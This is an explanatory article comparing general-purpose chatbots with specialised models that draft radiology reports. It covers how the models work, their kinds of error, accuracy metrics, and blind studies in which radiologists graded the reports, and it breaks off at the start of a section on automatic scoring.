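# General-purpose chatbots and specialised models for describing medical images: how reliable each is and how each goes wrong

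## How a model turns a medical image into text, and the ways the text can be wrong

A radiology report describes what an X-ray or scan shows, and is usually written by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images. Dermatologists write similar accounts of skin lesions, and pathologists of tissue under the microscope. Since about 2020, researchers and companies have built software that drafts this text directly from the image, partly because of a shortage of doctors to read the images. In the United Kingdom, demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024 while the radiologist workforce grew by 4.7%, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures that Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) quote in their *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*.

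Chatbots and specialised models that describe medical images are both vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept pictures of anything and were not built for medicine. Specialised models are trained on medical images and the reports that go with them, often by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Both kinds write fluent text that is sometimes false.

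### From pixels to sentences

Most current systems have three parts: an image encoder, an adapter and a language model (set out in Mehmood, Khan and colleagues' 2026 review, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*). MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft, is a good example because Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) published its dimensions in *MAIRA-2*.

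MAIRA-2 starts with an encoder, a neural network with 87 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model takes in each X-ray as a square of 518 by 518 pixels and divides it into 1,369 smaller squares, in 37 rows of 37, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder converts each small square into a long list of numbers, called a visual token, that describes what is there in relation to the rest of the picture. If the X-ray covers about 40 cm of the patient, each token represents a square roughly a centimetre wide.

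A language model cannot use these lists directly, because it works with its own lists, which represent words. The adapter, which in MAIRA-2 is a small four-layer network, converts the image lists into the language model's format. The resulting visual tokens go into the language model's input alongside ordinary text, such as the reason for the examination.

The language model writes the report one word at a time (strictly, one word or fragment of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary:

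P(next word | image, prompt, words written so far)

The model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats this until it produces a marker that ends the report. The probability of the whole report is the product of the probabilities at each step.

MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, has the same basic design but different sizes. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that its encoder reduces an image of 896 by 896 pixels to 256 tokens, and that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4's image encoder. However, developer guides from Anthropic and OpenAI show that their chatbots start similarly, by dividing an image into patches, which are 28 pixels wide for Claude and 32 for OpenAI's recent models.

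Details that the encoder captures can be lost before they reach the text. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tests this directly on four collections of skin images. MedSigLIP, the encoder in MedGemma, was used alone to choose the diagnosis whose name most closely matched the image. MedGemma chose from the same names by writing an answer. The encoder alone was more accurate on all four collections, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. Neither did well (MedGemma's accuracy ranged from 13% to 47%), but some of the distinctions the encoder picked up were evidently not reaching the text.

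### Why the text is fluent whatever the image shows

A language model learns by predicting the next word of real documents. The usual training score gives no special weight to the word "no", although that word reverses the meaning of a sentence in a radiology report. The model can also predict many words from the preceding text alone. Radiologists so often write "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" that a model can finish the phrase after "effusion or" without using the image. Grammar, vocabulary and the usual order of a report all come from text, so the model needs the image only for the facts. Nothing in the basic design checks the finished sentence against the image. The report therefore reads just as well when the encoder has handled the image badly, and models have even described images that nobody supplied.

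In about 75% of the reports in the dataset, radiologists compare the new X-ray with an earlier one. Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without giving it any earlier films or reports, and it still wrote comparisons at close to that rate. It had learned from the reports to write "unchanged", which is one way that fine-tuning can add false content. When the training data included the earlier studies, the model wrote far fewer comparisons in cases where no earlier study was available. Similarly, a model trained without side views mentioned them at about the background rate of 36%, and training with them reduced the baseless mentions to 5.1%.

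A harsher test is to swap the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray for which the opposite answer was correct. LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, answered Yes to every question. Three models did respond to the image: MedGemma 1.5 and two general-purpose open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL. Even these kept between 46% and 52% of their originally correct answers after the swap, although all of those answers were now wrong.

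Developers can try to reduce errors while the model is generating text. Mall and colleagues say that Harrison.Rad 1.5 uses a method inspired by contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of word probabilities to reduce bias and invented content. They give few details of their version.

### Three groups of model

Headlines tend to set "medical AI" against "ChatGPT", which merges two quite different groups under the first name. There are really three groups to keep apart:

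- **Commercial chatbots**: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini.
- **Open medical models**, which anyone can download and run: MedGemma and MAIRA-2, LLaVA-Med, Alibaba's Lingshu, and MedVersa from Harvard.
- **Commercial specialised products**: AIRead, from the South Korean company Soombit.ai, and Harrison.Rad, from Harrison.ai.

The last two groups can differ greatly. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AIRead with four open medical models on the X-rays of 478 emergency patients. In 0.3% of their gradings of AIRead's reports, reviewers found content that a single frontal film could not support, compared with 5.4% to 17.4% for the open models. The paper lists Soombit.ai among its affiliations, and AIRead was the only closed model tested, so the study is thin evidence about commercial products in general, though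 it is good evidence that a result for MedGemma or Lingshu does not carry over to them.

The groups differ most obviously in their training data. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists over 33 million medical image-text pairs for tuning the encoder, but 32.6 million of them are small patches of tissue slides and only 231,483 are chest X-rays with reports. MAIRA-2 learned from 510,848 examples, all of them chest X-rays. LLaVA-Med learned largely from figures in published biomedical articles, which are very different from the images a hospital handles daily. The commercial developers have more radiology data. Mall and colleagues report about 6.5 million studies for Harrison.Rad 1.5, and AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* gives 8.8 million chest X-ray reports from 42 institutions for KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model. There is little to compare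 for the chatbots, since OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on.

The groups also differ in the image data they receive. Hospitals store images as DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) files, which hold the full range of grey values and facts about the scan, often including the physical size of a pixel. Lim and colleagues gave all five of their models these files. Chatbot users normally upload an exported copy or a photograph of a screen. Anthropic's *Vision* guide lists JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP as the formats Claude accepts, and neither Claude nor OpenAI's models receive the file's metadata. Without a scale in the picture, a chatbot cannot reliably give the size of a nodule in millimetres.

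A specialised model may well work from a coarser picture than a chatbot does, although chatbots are often said to work from compressed or shrunken images. Claude's newest models shrink an image only when its longer side exceeds 2,576 pixels or it needs too many patches, and GPT-6 Astra by default keeps the original dimensions of all but enormous images. Both limits are well above MAIRA-2's 518 pixels and MedGemma's 896.

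The export does more harm to a CT scan, because CT measures density on a scale that runs past 2,000 units and a common JPEG has only 256 shades of grey. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way around this limit for developers who have the original file. The encoder accepts only flat colour pictures, so the developers put three versions of each slice into the red, green and blue channels: one covers the whole range from air to dense bone, one the soft tissues, and one the narrow band in which fresh bleeding in the brain shows up. Someone who exports a single grey JPEG keeps only one of these views. They also choose the slice, which is already part of interpreting the scan. MedGemma 1.5 takes up to 85 slices per query, evenly spaced if the scan has more, so a small lesion can still fall between them.

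Whether a model sees earlier scans depends on how it is set up as much as on the model itself. MAIRA-2 accepts a previous X-ray and its report, and Harrison.Rad 1.5 accepts earlier studies and the patient's history. Chatbots accept several images at once (20 per message on Claude's website), so a patient who has an earlier scan can upload it too. But many tests of these models supply only one image. Lim and colleagues withheld earlier scans and clinical notes from every model, including MAIRA-2, which was designed to use them.

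Anthropic says it did not design Claude to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CTs or MRIs. OpenAI describes its models as unsuitable for specialised medical images such as CT scans and tells developers not to use them for medical advice. Google offers MedGemma 1.5 as a starting point for developers and does not intend it to be deployed without clinical fine-tuning. Harrison.ai, a commercial developer, releases Harrison.Rad 1.5 for research only, and no regulator has cleared it for clinical use. However, Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*, reports that South Korea's regulator approved M4CXR, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, as a Class 3 medical device in June 2026.

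### Reporting, answering and diagnosing

Researchers test these models on three tasks, and doing well on one is only weak evidence of doing well on the others. In report generation, the model writes the findings as free text and selects what to mention. In question answering, someone directs the model to a particular finding by asking about it, such as whether there is fluid around the lung. In diagnosis, the model names one condition, usually from a list.

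Google's figures for MedGemma 1.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a chatbot model that Gemini 4 has since replaced, show how much the choice of task can affect which model does better.

| Task | Test | MedGemma 1.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report generation | Chest X-rays, match with the radiologist's findings (RadGraph F1) | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Question answering | Radiology questions, word overlap with the right answer | 48.1 | 60.9 |
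| Diagnosis | Skin conditions, four options, % correct | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| Diagnosis | Diabetic eye disease, five grades, % correct | 76.8 | 63.4 |

The specialised model scores higher on writing reports but lower on answering questions, and the two diagnosis tests give conflicting results. Its higher score on reports may also be partly due to style. MedGemma was trained on reports from the same collection as the test, and Google's 2025 report on the first MedGemma says the score is sensitive to how a report is phrased.

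The same model can seem more or less reliable depending on how it is tested. In Google's own test on CT scans, the testers asked MedGemma about each condition separately. *MedScribe* (2026) describes a different test on the same collection, in which the model wrote one full report and software then extracted the conditions from it. The paper calls these "strictly different tasks" and predicts that MedGemma will score lower on the second. Asking the model about a collapsed lung doesn't show whether it would have mentioned one unprompted, which is often what matters in a clinic.

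Some studies cited in favour of specialised models tested how well they summarise existing text, not how well they describe images. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a custom model from Rad AI the findings that radiologists at Moffitt Cancer Center had already written. Rad AI funded the work. In *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?*, Carey reported that LLM-RadSum outperformed GPT-4o, but it was also summarising written CT and MRI findings.

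### Three kinds of error

In an invented case, a 70-year-old is short of breath and has one frontal chest X-ray, which is all the model receives. The X-ray shows a little fluid around the left lung (a pleural effusion) and a small round spot in the upper right lung (a nodule). The heart is of normal size, and there is no pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung).

| Description | Text | Fault |
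|---|---|---|
| Correct | Small left pleural effusion. Nodule in the right upper lung. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax. | None |
| Omission | Small left pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax. | The nodule is missing |
| False finding | Small left pleural effusion. Nodule in the right upper lung. Enlarged heart. No pneumothorax. | The heart is normal |
| Unsupported statement | Small left pleural effusion. Nodule in the right upper lung, unchanged since the previous film. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax. | The model had no previous film |

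An omission is a finding that is in the image but missing from the description, and a false finding is one that is in the description but not in the image. An unsupported statement is one that the supplied image could not justify even if it were true. For example, the nodule in the last description may be unchanged, but the supplied image could not show that.

Lim and colleagues give real examples of each kind of error. Lingshu left out a large pneumothorax in a 26-year-old with chest pain. MedVersa reported a pneumothorax in a 35-year-old who had none. For the 26-year-old, MedVersa included a statement about communication with a physician, which an X-ray cannot show.

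Many authors would call some or all of these errors "hallucination", but studies define the word differently, and their hallucination rates are comparable only if the definitions match. Lim and colleagues use it for information that nobody could derive from a single frontal film, so MedVersa's invented pneumothorax does not count. Mehmood and colleagues define a hallucinated finding as one that is not present in the image, which would include the pneumothorax.

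Omissions may well be the most common of the three. When a chest radiologist corrected 20 of MAIRA-2's reports for Bannur and colleagues, 15 of the 25 corrections added something the model had left out. Most were minor, but the only two errors that mattered clinically were both omissions. The sample was small, and only one radiologist checked it.

Plausible errors are the hardest to catch. Any doctor would have noticed if the invented report had placed the nodule in the liver. An enlarged heart in a breathless 70-year-old with fluid around the lung is easier to miss, because heart failure commonly produces that combination. Models are likely to make this kind of mistake because they pick probable words, so when the image does not guide them well, they tend to repeat what reports of similar patients usually say. To find the error, a reader has to go back to the film and measure the heart,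 which is the work the draft was supposed to save. Omissions are in one respect even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to check. Wrongly reporting a nodule as "unchanged since the previous film" can also do harm, because doctors worry much less about a nodule that has stayed the same for years than about a new one, and the reader cannot disprove the claim from the current film alone.

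Readers can't tell whether a report is accurate from how well it is written. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, radiologists rated the language of Lingshu's reports clear in 88.0% of gradings, compared with 78.1% for reports by human radiologists, but Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraxes in the study.

### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

Suppose 100 people have chest X-rays and 20 of them have a pleural effusion. A model reports an effusion in 15 of those 20, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it correctly flags, is 75%. It reports no effusion in 72 of the other 80, so its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, is 90%. The five missed effusions are omissions. The eight it reported wrongly are false findings, and they make up about a third of the 23 effusions it reported, even with a specificity of 90%.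 Neither figure measures unsupported statements, so a model can score well on both and still invent comparisons with films it never received.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. The model in this example is right in 87 cases out of 100, but a program that always wrote "no effusion" would be right in 80 and would miss every effusion. Researchers therefore sometimes report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. LLaVA-Med answered Yes to every question by Lotfinia and colleagues that asked whether a finding was present, which gave it an accuracy of 59.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50.0%.

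Models also differ in how they trade missed findings against false ones. Lim and colleagues checked X-ray reports against CT scans taken the same day, which showed an effusion in 202 patients and none in 276. MedGemma's reports identified 145 of the effusions and described 69 that were not there. MedVersa's identified 97 and described only 8 that were not there. CT shows small amounts of fluid that an X-ray cannot, so some of the misses are due to the limits of X-rays. Which model is better depends on whether a missed effusion or an unnecessary follow-up would harm the patient more.

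Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 45 of them are correct. If only 30 are correct, the model is overconfident, and a doctor who accepts all 50 will accept 20 mistakes. Good calibration would let a clinic send the doubtful cases to a human reader first, but it would not show that an answer came from the image. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the part of the X-ray where radiologists had marked the finding, to see which correct answers depended on it. The models had been no more confident in those answers than in the ones that stayed correct when that part was covered.

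## Studies in which clinicians grade the reports without knowing who wrote them

The most direct way to check whether a description is right is to have a doctor compare it with the image. In a blind reader study, the graders, usually radiologists, look at an X-ray and read several unsigned reports on it in random order. A radiologist wrote one of the reports when the patient came in, and models wrote the others. The graders score all of them on the same scale.

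Graders need to assess radiologists' reports alongside the model's because radiologists often disagree with each other. A serious miss in 17% of gradings of a model's reports is less alarming when the same graders found one in 14% of gradings of the radiologists' reports. The graders aren't told who wrote each report because a doctor who knows that a machine wrote it may search it harder for mistakes, or may trust it too much.

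The blinding is never complete, because models have recognisable habits. In the largest comparison of specialised models described here, MedGemma's reports had a median length of 275 words, while the radiologists' had a median of five, so a grader who had read a few of MedGemma's could hardly mistake the next one for a radiologist's. One of the three graders consistently gave MedGemma's long lists low marks for language.

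### RADPEER and clinical acceptability

Two scales recur in these studies. The American College of Radiology developed the first, RADPEER, so that radiologists could check each other's work. The grader looks at the images and gives the report one of three scores:

- **1**: the grader agrees with the report.
- **2**: the grader disagrees, but the miss is understandable.
- **3**: the grader disagrees, and the miss is unacceptable.

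Scores of 2 and 3 also carry a letter, "a" if the miss is unlikely to matter clinically and "b" if it is likely to. The worst RADPEER grade is 3b, which marks an unacceptable miss of the second kind. A report that leaves out a faint nodule hidden behind a rib might get a 2b, and one that leaves out an obvious nodule might get a 3b.

Clinical acceptability measures how much work a report needs before a doctor could sign it. Lim and colleagues, whose comparison of five specialised models uses both scales, define four grades:

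| Grade | What the grader found |
|---|---|
| Acceptable as is | Accurate and clear, ready to sign |
| Acceptable with minor revision | Generally accurate, but awkward in places or short on detail such as severity |
| Acceptable only with major revision | A finding left out, or misleading wording, so that several sentences need rewriting |
| Not acceptable | Major factual errors that make the report unsafe even after editing |

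In the study's main analysis, a report is clinically acceptable if it received one of the top two grades. A stricter definition includes only the top grade. Of the radiologists' own reports, 74.3% were acceptable under the first definition and 43.5% under the second.

Neither scale separates omissions from false findings. A report can get the lowest grade for omitting a collapsed lung or for describing one that isn't there, and the published percentages count both errors together.

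### Five specialised models in a Korean emergency department

Lim and colleagues studied chest X-rays from 478 adults who came to the emergency department of a large Korean hospital with fever or breathing symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. All of them also had a CT scan the same day. AIRead and four open medical models each wrote a report on every X-ray. Three chest radiologists, all of whom co-wrote the paper, graded these five reports and a radiologist's report for each patient, giving 1,434 gradings for each model and 1,434 for the radiologists' reports.

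| | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADPEER 3b, % | 13.9 | 5.3 | 16.8 | 24.5 | 25.9 | 43.0 |
| RADPEER 2b or 3b, % | 30.3 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.8 | 38.4 | 57.1 |
| Acceptable, at most minor revision, % | 74.3 | 84.5 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Acceptable as is, % | 43.5 | 58.2 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 25.3 |
| Hallucination, % | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 17.4 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
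| Median length, words | 5 | 10 | 275 | 19 | 46 | 32 |

AIRead did better than the radiologists on every measure of quality in the table except hallucinations, where the difference was small and could be due to chance. Of the open models, MedGemma came closest to the radiologists. It received more 3b grades than they did, but did not clearly differ from them in its overall rate of clinically important misses or its share of reports acceptable as written. Lingshu received a 3b in more than 40% of gradings.

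The hallucination figures count only unsupported references to a side view, the patient's history, a comparison with an earlier film, or a measurement. False findings lower a model's RADPEER and acceptability grades instead, so MAIRA-2's 17.4% does not measure how often its reports describe disease that isn't there.

The radiologists' hallucination rate of 0.1% is low largely because of which reports were counted. Before the grading, the researchers removed 19 patients whose original reports made comparisons and two whose reports relied heavily on clinical information. They also left three patients whose original reports included measurements out of the hallucination count. These exclusions removed nearly everything that could have been counted as a hallucination by the radiologists, who often have a real earlier film to refer to anyway. In the one remaining case, the grader was actually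 objecting to a false finding. AIRead's rate of 0.3% (four of 1,425 gradings) is more informative because nobody had filtered its reports in this way.

### Why the radiologists did not score higher

The researchers used software to extract the findings from each report, then compared them with what the same-day CT scans showed. This comparison makes it harder to conclude from the table that AIRead reads chest X-rays better than a radiologist.

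| Finding (patients who had it on CT) | Radiologists: found | Radiologists: wrongly reported | AIRead: found | AIRead: wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung (257) | 156 | 33 | 200 | 65 |
| Pleural effusion (202) | 87 | 7 | 138 | 22 |
| Nodule or mass (112) | 23 | 11 | 41 | 46 |
| Enlarged heart (75) | 16 | 7 | 65 | 89 |
| Pneumothorax (9) | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

AIRead detected 69% of the true instances of these five findings, and the radiologists detected 44%. AIRead also reported 222 false findings, nearly four times the radiologists' 59. The graders scored the reports from the X-ray alone, because the CT review came afterwards. Overall they preferred the reports that mentioned more, but a hospital that has to follow up every suspected nodule might not share that preference.

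The radiologists probably saw some of the findings they left out. Reports in Korea are short, and a median of five words leaves room for little besides the reason the patient is ill. Radiologists are unlikely to have overlooked an enlarged heart in 59 of 75 patients. More likely, many of them thought it wasn't worth mentioning in someone who had come in with a fever, but a grader cannot tell whether a radiologist missed a finding or chose not to report it.

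Trainees wrote about three-quarters of the original reports, but this does not explain the radiologists' score. According to the supplement by Lim and colleagues, the 3b rate was 13.3% for trainees' reports and 15.8% for those of fully qualified radiologists. However, the qualified radiologists' reports date from March 2024 onwards, when junior doctors across the country were on strike and specialists had to cover the emergency department on top of their normal work. On the other hand, some radiologists may have seen the CT before they finished the X-ray report, which would have improved their score.

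The set-up also suited some models better than others. Soombit.ai trained AIRead on about 14 million chest X-rays and their reports, many of them from 11 Korean hospitals, so it had probably learned the brief style that Korean graders expect. The researchers prompted MedGemma with "Describe this X-ray" and did not ask for a radiology report, so a rambling 275-word answer is unsurprising. They followed the developers' recommendations, but a better prompt might well have made MedGemma's reports shorter and clearer. They also used the smallest MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, because the larger version that accepts images was not yet available.

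MedGemma did well on RADPEER but got the lowest marks for language; graders judged its reports clear in 69.7% of gradings. Lim and colleagues think both results came from its long lists of possible findings. For the 26-year-old with a large pneumothorax, for example, MedGemma reported the pneumothorax but also suggested that the lung compressed by the air might be a tumour, an infection, fluid or consolidation. A list like that is likely to include the right answer, but a doctor would still have to work out which item it was.

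The graders also often disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For RADPEER 3b it was 0.47 on Lingshu's reports, 0.21 on the radiologists' and 0.07 on AIRead's. Combined with the 3b rates, these values imply that when one grader gave a Lingshu report a 3b, each of the others did the same about 70% of the time, compared with about 32% for the radiologists' reports and 12% for AIRead's. Most of Lingshu's failures, such as the nine pneumothoraxes it missed, were obvious to all the graders, while most of AIRead's were one grader's opinion. This favours AIRead, but it also means that its exact figure of 5.3% depends heavily on who did the grading.

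Neither the models nor the radiologists were reliable on rare findings. All five models and the radiologists missed all ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs, often from tuberculosis) and the single case of free air in the abdomen. Both findings are hard to see on X-rays, so CT is a harsh standard here, but missing either can be very serious.

One author works for Soombit.ai. Blind grading protects against favouritism in the marks, but not in the choice of models, patients and prompts. AIRead is for research use only, and no regulator has cleared it. The result needs repeating at a hospital that writes longer reports and has no connection to the company. Until then, it is reasonable to say that a closed specialised model's reports got better grades than those of one hospital's emergency radiologists, and that four open ones mostly did worse than the radiologists.

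### Gemini and GPT-4 in blind comparisons

Lim and colleagues did not test any general-purpose chatbot, so their results don't show whether a specialised model beats ChatGPT or Gemini. In a study published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in March 2026, Hong, Song, O'Riordan and colleagues (named by Amedeo, a listing service for medical papers) compared Gemini 2.5 with three systems for chest X-rays: Harrison.Rad 1, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX, a research agent that uses several X-ray tools before it answers.

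The detailed results come by way of Harrison.ai, which makes one of the four. Mall and colleagues, who work there, give these figures:

| Model | Hallucination rate, % | Chosen as the best report, range across readers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 5.7 | 39.2 to 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 10.8 | 5.7 to 9.4 |
| MAIRA-2 | 19.3 | not given |
| MedRAX | 53.8 | not given |

In a test of four models on 212 chest X-rays, readers accepted up to 75.5% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports, against 16% to 57% for the others, according to *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* by Seah, Harrison.ai's chief medical and AI officer. Gemini had the second-lowest hallucination rate, but readers chose it least often. They chose MedRAX more often, although more than half of its reports contained a hallucination.

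The low hallucination rate and the low preference can both be correct because they measure different things. In an interview for the Radiological Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, defined a hallucination as a mention of something that was not in the model's input, such as an earlier scan that never took place. If the study used that definition, as it probably did, its hallucination rate is a poor measure of how well Gemini found disease. For example, a program that wrote "normal chest X-ray" for every patient would have a hallucination rate of zero, but radiologists would not choose its reports for patients who were sick.

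The Korean study shows the same pattern. Lingshu had fewer hallucinations than MAIRA-2 (11.0% against 17.4%), but graders gave it a 3b far more often (43.0% against 24.5%). It referred less often to earlier films it had not been given, but it missed much more of what was in the film it was describing. Gemini's position in Hong's study probably has a similar cause. Radiologists may also mind an unsupported comparison less than a missed finding, because they can quickly delete "unchanged since the previous film" if there was no previous film.

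Readers named only the best of four reports, so coming second did not raise a model's preference score. If Gemini's report had been the best on eight X-rays out of 100, its score would have been 8% whether it came second or last on the other 92. The acceptance rates would help to distinguish these cases, but Seah gives a single range for the other three models.

Gemini's style may also have counted against it, because general-purpose models tend to write at length. In the Moffitt Cancer Center comparison, which tested summarising rather than image reading, graders rated the general-purpose model's text "significantly less concise" than the specialised model's or the radiologists', TechTarget reports, even though the researchers had asked for brevity. The habit could easily carry over to describing images, and a longer report takes longer to check even when it is no less accurate.

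In the RSNA interview, Hong described a comparison of four models of the same types, apparently this study, and gave acceptability rates of 28% to 67% and hallucination rates of 5% to 55%. The hallucination range fits Harrison.ai's figures. The acceptability range is narrower than Seah's, perhaps because Seah quotes individual readers and Hong quotes averages. Either way, the specialised systems differed more from each other than the best of them did from the chatbot, so someone who chose a specialised model without checking which one could have ended up with a weak one, such as MedRAX.

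The chatbot also came last in an earlier comparison. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) compared an early version of AIRead with radiologists and GPT-4Vision, an OpenAI model from 2023. Readers ranked GPT-4Vision's reports lowest in 73.6% of cases, according to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*.

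In both studies, radiologists grading chest X-ray reports blind preferred a good specialised model's report to a chatbot's. The finding is more credible because the two studies tested different chatbots and different specialised models. However, the developers have since replaced both chatbots with much stronger ones. Studies of this kind have not yet shown how large the gap is today or, for the weaker open models, which report radiologists would prefer.

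### How close the best models come to radiologists

Blind grading also shows how close models come to radiologists in writing acceptable reports. In the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, 113 participants made 2,840 evaluations of reports on 117 cases. They rated 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists' reports, according to Mall and colleagues. Seah describes the participants as radiologists at the College's annual meeting and the ratings as blind. Harrison.ai is a more believable source for this result than for results in its favour, because this one is unfavourable to the company.

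Another test used Soombit.ai's KARA-CXR on several groups of patients. According to AuntMinnie, seven chest radiologists judged the reports without a reference report for comparison. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) gives acceptability rates of 88.4% for the model's reports and 89.2% for the radiologists'. Fewer of the model's reports than the radiologists' were usable without changes.

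*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), gives acceptability rates for the 2025 comparison with GPT-4Vision. According to Hong and colleagues, readers accepted 70.5% of the reports from the early version of AIRead and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports, but about 30% of GPT-4Vision's. In that study, "accepted" meant accepted without any changes, a stricter test than the one used in the Korean emergency department.

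| Model | Account | Model's reports acceptable, % | Radiologists' reports acceptable, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead, early version | Huang and colleagues | 70.5 | 73.3 | −2.8 |
| AIRead | Lim and colleagues | 84.5 | 74.3 | +10.2 |
| KARA-CXR | ReachMD | 88.4 | 89.2 | −0.8 |
| Harrison.Rad 1 | Mall and colleagues | 65.4 | 79.6 | −14.2 |

Comparing a model with the radiologists in the same study is safer than comparing models' scores across studies. As the radiologists' column shows, their reports were acceptable in 73.3% to 89.2% of gradings, depending on the patients, the graders and the meaning of "acceptable". AIRead beat the radiologists in its study by ten points and KARA-CXR only roughly matched those in its own, even though KARA-CXR had the higher score (88.4% against 84.5%).

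Three of the four rows also concern models from one company's line of products, and the model in the fourth fell well short of radiologists. The table therefore does not show that specialised models in general have caught up.

How often graders accept a model's reports depends partly on the patients, because normal X-rays are easier to report. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes Google's own evaluation of MedGemma, in which experts rated the model's report as good as the original or better for 68% of normal studies but only 49% of abnormal ones. In the Korean emergency department, all the patients had needed a CT, and the radiologists had found something abnormal in two-thirds of them. The same model's reports would probably be accepted more often in a clinic that mostly screens healthy people.

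The results also depend on what the graders are asked. Google's experts judged 81% of MedGemma's reports likely to lead to the same clinical decision as the original report, or a better one. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 71.4% acceptability that Lim and colleagues found, because a report can be badly written, or miss a minor finding, and still lead to the right treatment. It can also lead to the same decision as an original report that was wrong. Google tested MedGemma on X-rays from a collection that also supplied its training reports, so the model had already learned from similar material.

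Huang and colleagues report that Tanno and colleagues found a similar dependence on the source of the images in 2025. Graders considered a model's chest X-ray reports at least as good as clinicians' in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another. Both the model's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors, so a preferred report was not necessarily free of serious mistakes.

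In the more encouraging results, the models find more abnormalities than radiologists report but also raise more false alarms. According to ReachMD, KARA-CXR was more sensitive than radiologists to abnormalities that needed follow-up, but less specific. AIRead showed the same trade-off when checked against CT. The early version of AIRead, however, had slightly more missed findings than the radiologists (18.5% against 17.8% of gradings) and also more false ones (11.3% against 9.7%).

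Most of the chest radiologists whom the KARA-CXR researchers surveyed did not think its reports were reliable enough to replace a radiologist's, even though the two had nearly equal acceptability rates. Their view is sensible, because an acceptability rate of 88.4% means that more than one report in nine needs major revision or is unusable, and the rate does not show which ones.

### How good the studies are

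Huang and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed study, up to 15 May 2026, of language models that write or help to write medical imaging reports. They found 101, of which 36 dealt with chest X-rays. The study by Lim and colleagues came out in June, too late to be included. The review is broader than the subject here, because 40 of the studies looked at drafting, structuring or summarising reports rather than writing them directly from an image.

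The reviewers rated the risk of bias in each of the 101 studies, meaning the chance that the study's design pushed the result in one direction. They rated the risk low in none, moderate in 15, high in 72 and serious, the worst rating, in 14. Only five studies were prospective or took place in a real clinical workflow. The most common design was to run a model on old images and score the output.

For 68 of the studies, mostly tests of that kind, the reviewers used their own checklist, and its details show where the trouble lies:

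- **Blinding.** 61 had a high risk of bias because graders could have known which reports came from the model, or because the paper was unclear about it.
- **Independence of the test.** 57 had a high risk and two a serious one, often because the test images might have overlapped with the training images. Many researchers use the same few public collections of chest X-rays.
- **Failed reports.** All 68 had a high or serious risk here. If a model produces nothing, or half a sentence, and the researchers quietly leave that case out, the rest of its reports look better than the model is.

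The third problem can affect even a well-blinded study, because graders can only mark the reports they receive, and these may leave out failures that a hospital would receive.

Only 36 of the 101 studies reported any clinically meaningful human judgement of quality, safety or time. Most of the others relied at least partly on automatic scores for similar wording. Six studies gave usable figures on whether experts accepted the reports, six on errors and two on blind preference. Huang and colleagues had planned to combine results statistically, but no two studies had measured the same outcome in a compatible way. One counted reports, while another counted every grading, even when several were of the same report. The figures of 70.5% and 73.3% for the early AIRead and its radiologists, for example, are each based on 8,580 gradings of a much smaller number of X-rays.

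The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptance, preference, safety and workload. Their checklist is not a validated instrument, and they did not measure how often two reviewers would have given the same rating, so the exact split between "high" and "serious" is not very reliable. They also left out preprints, where results for the newest models usually appear first. Reviewers using a different checklist would probably still have found that no study had a low risk of bias, because so few of the studies followed a model's reports through an ordinary working day.

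## Automatic scoring against reference reports and known findings

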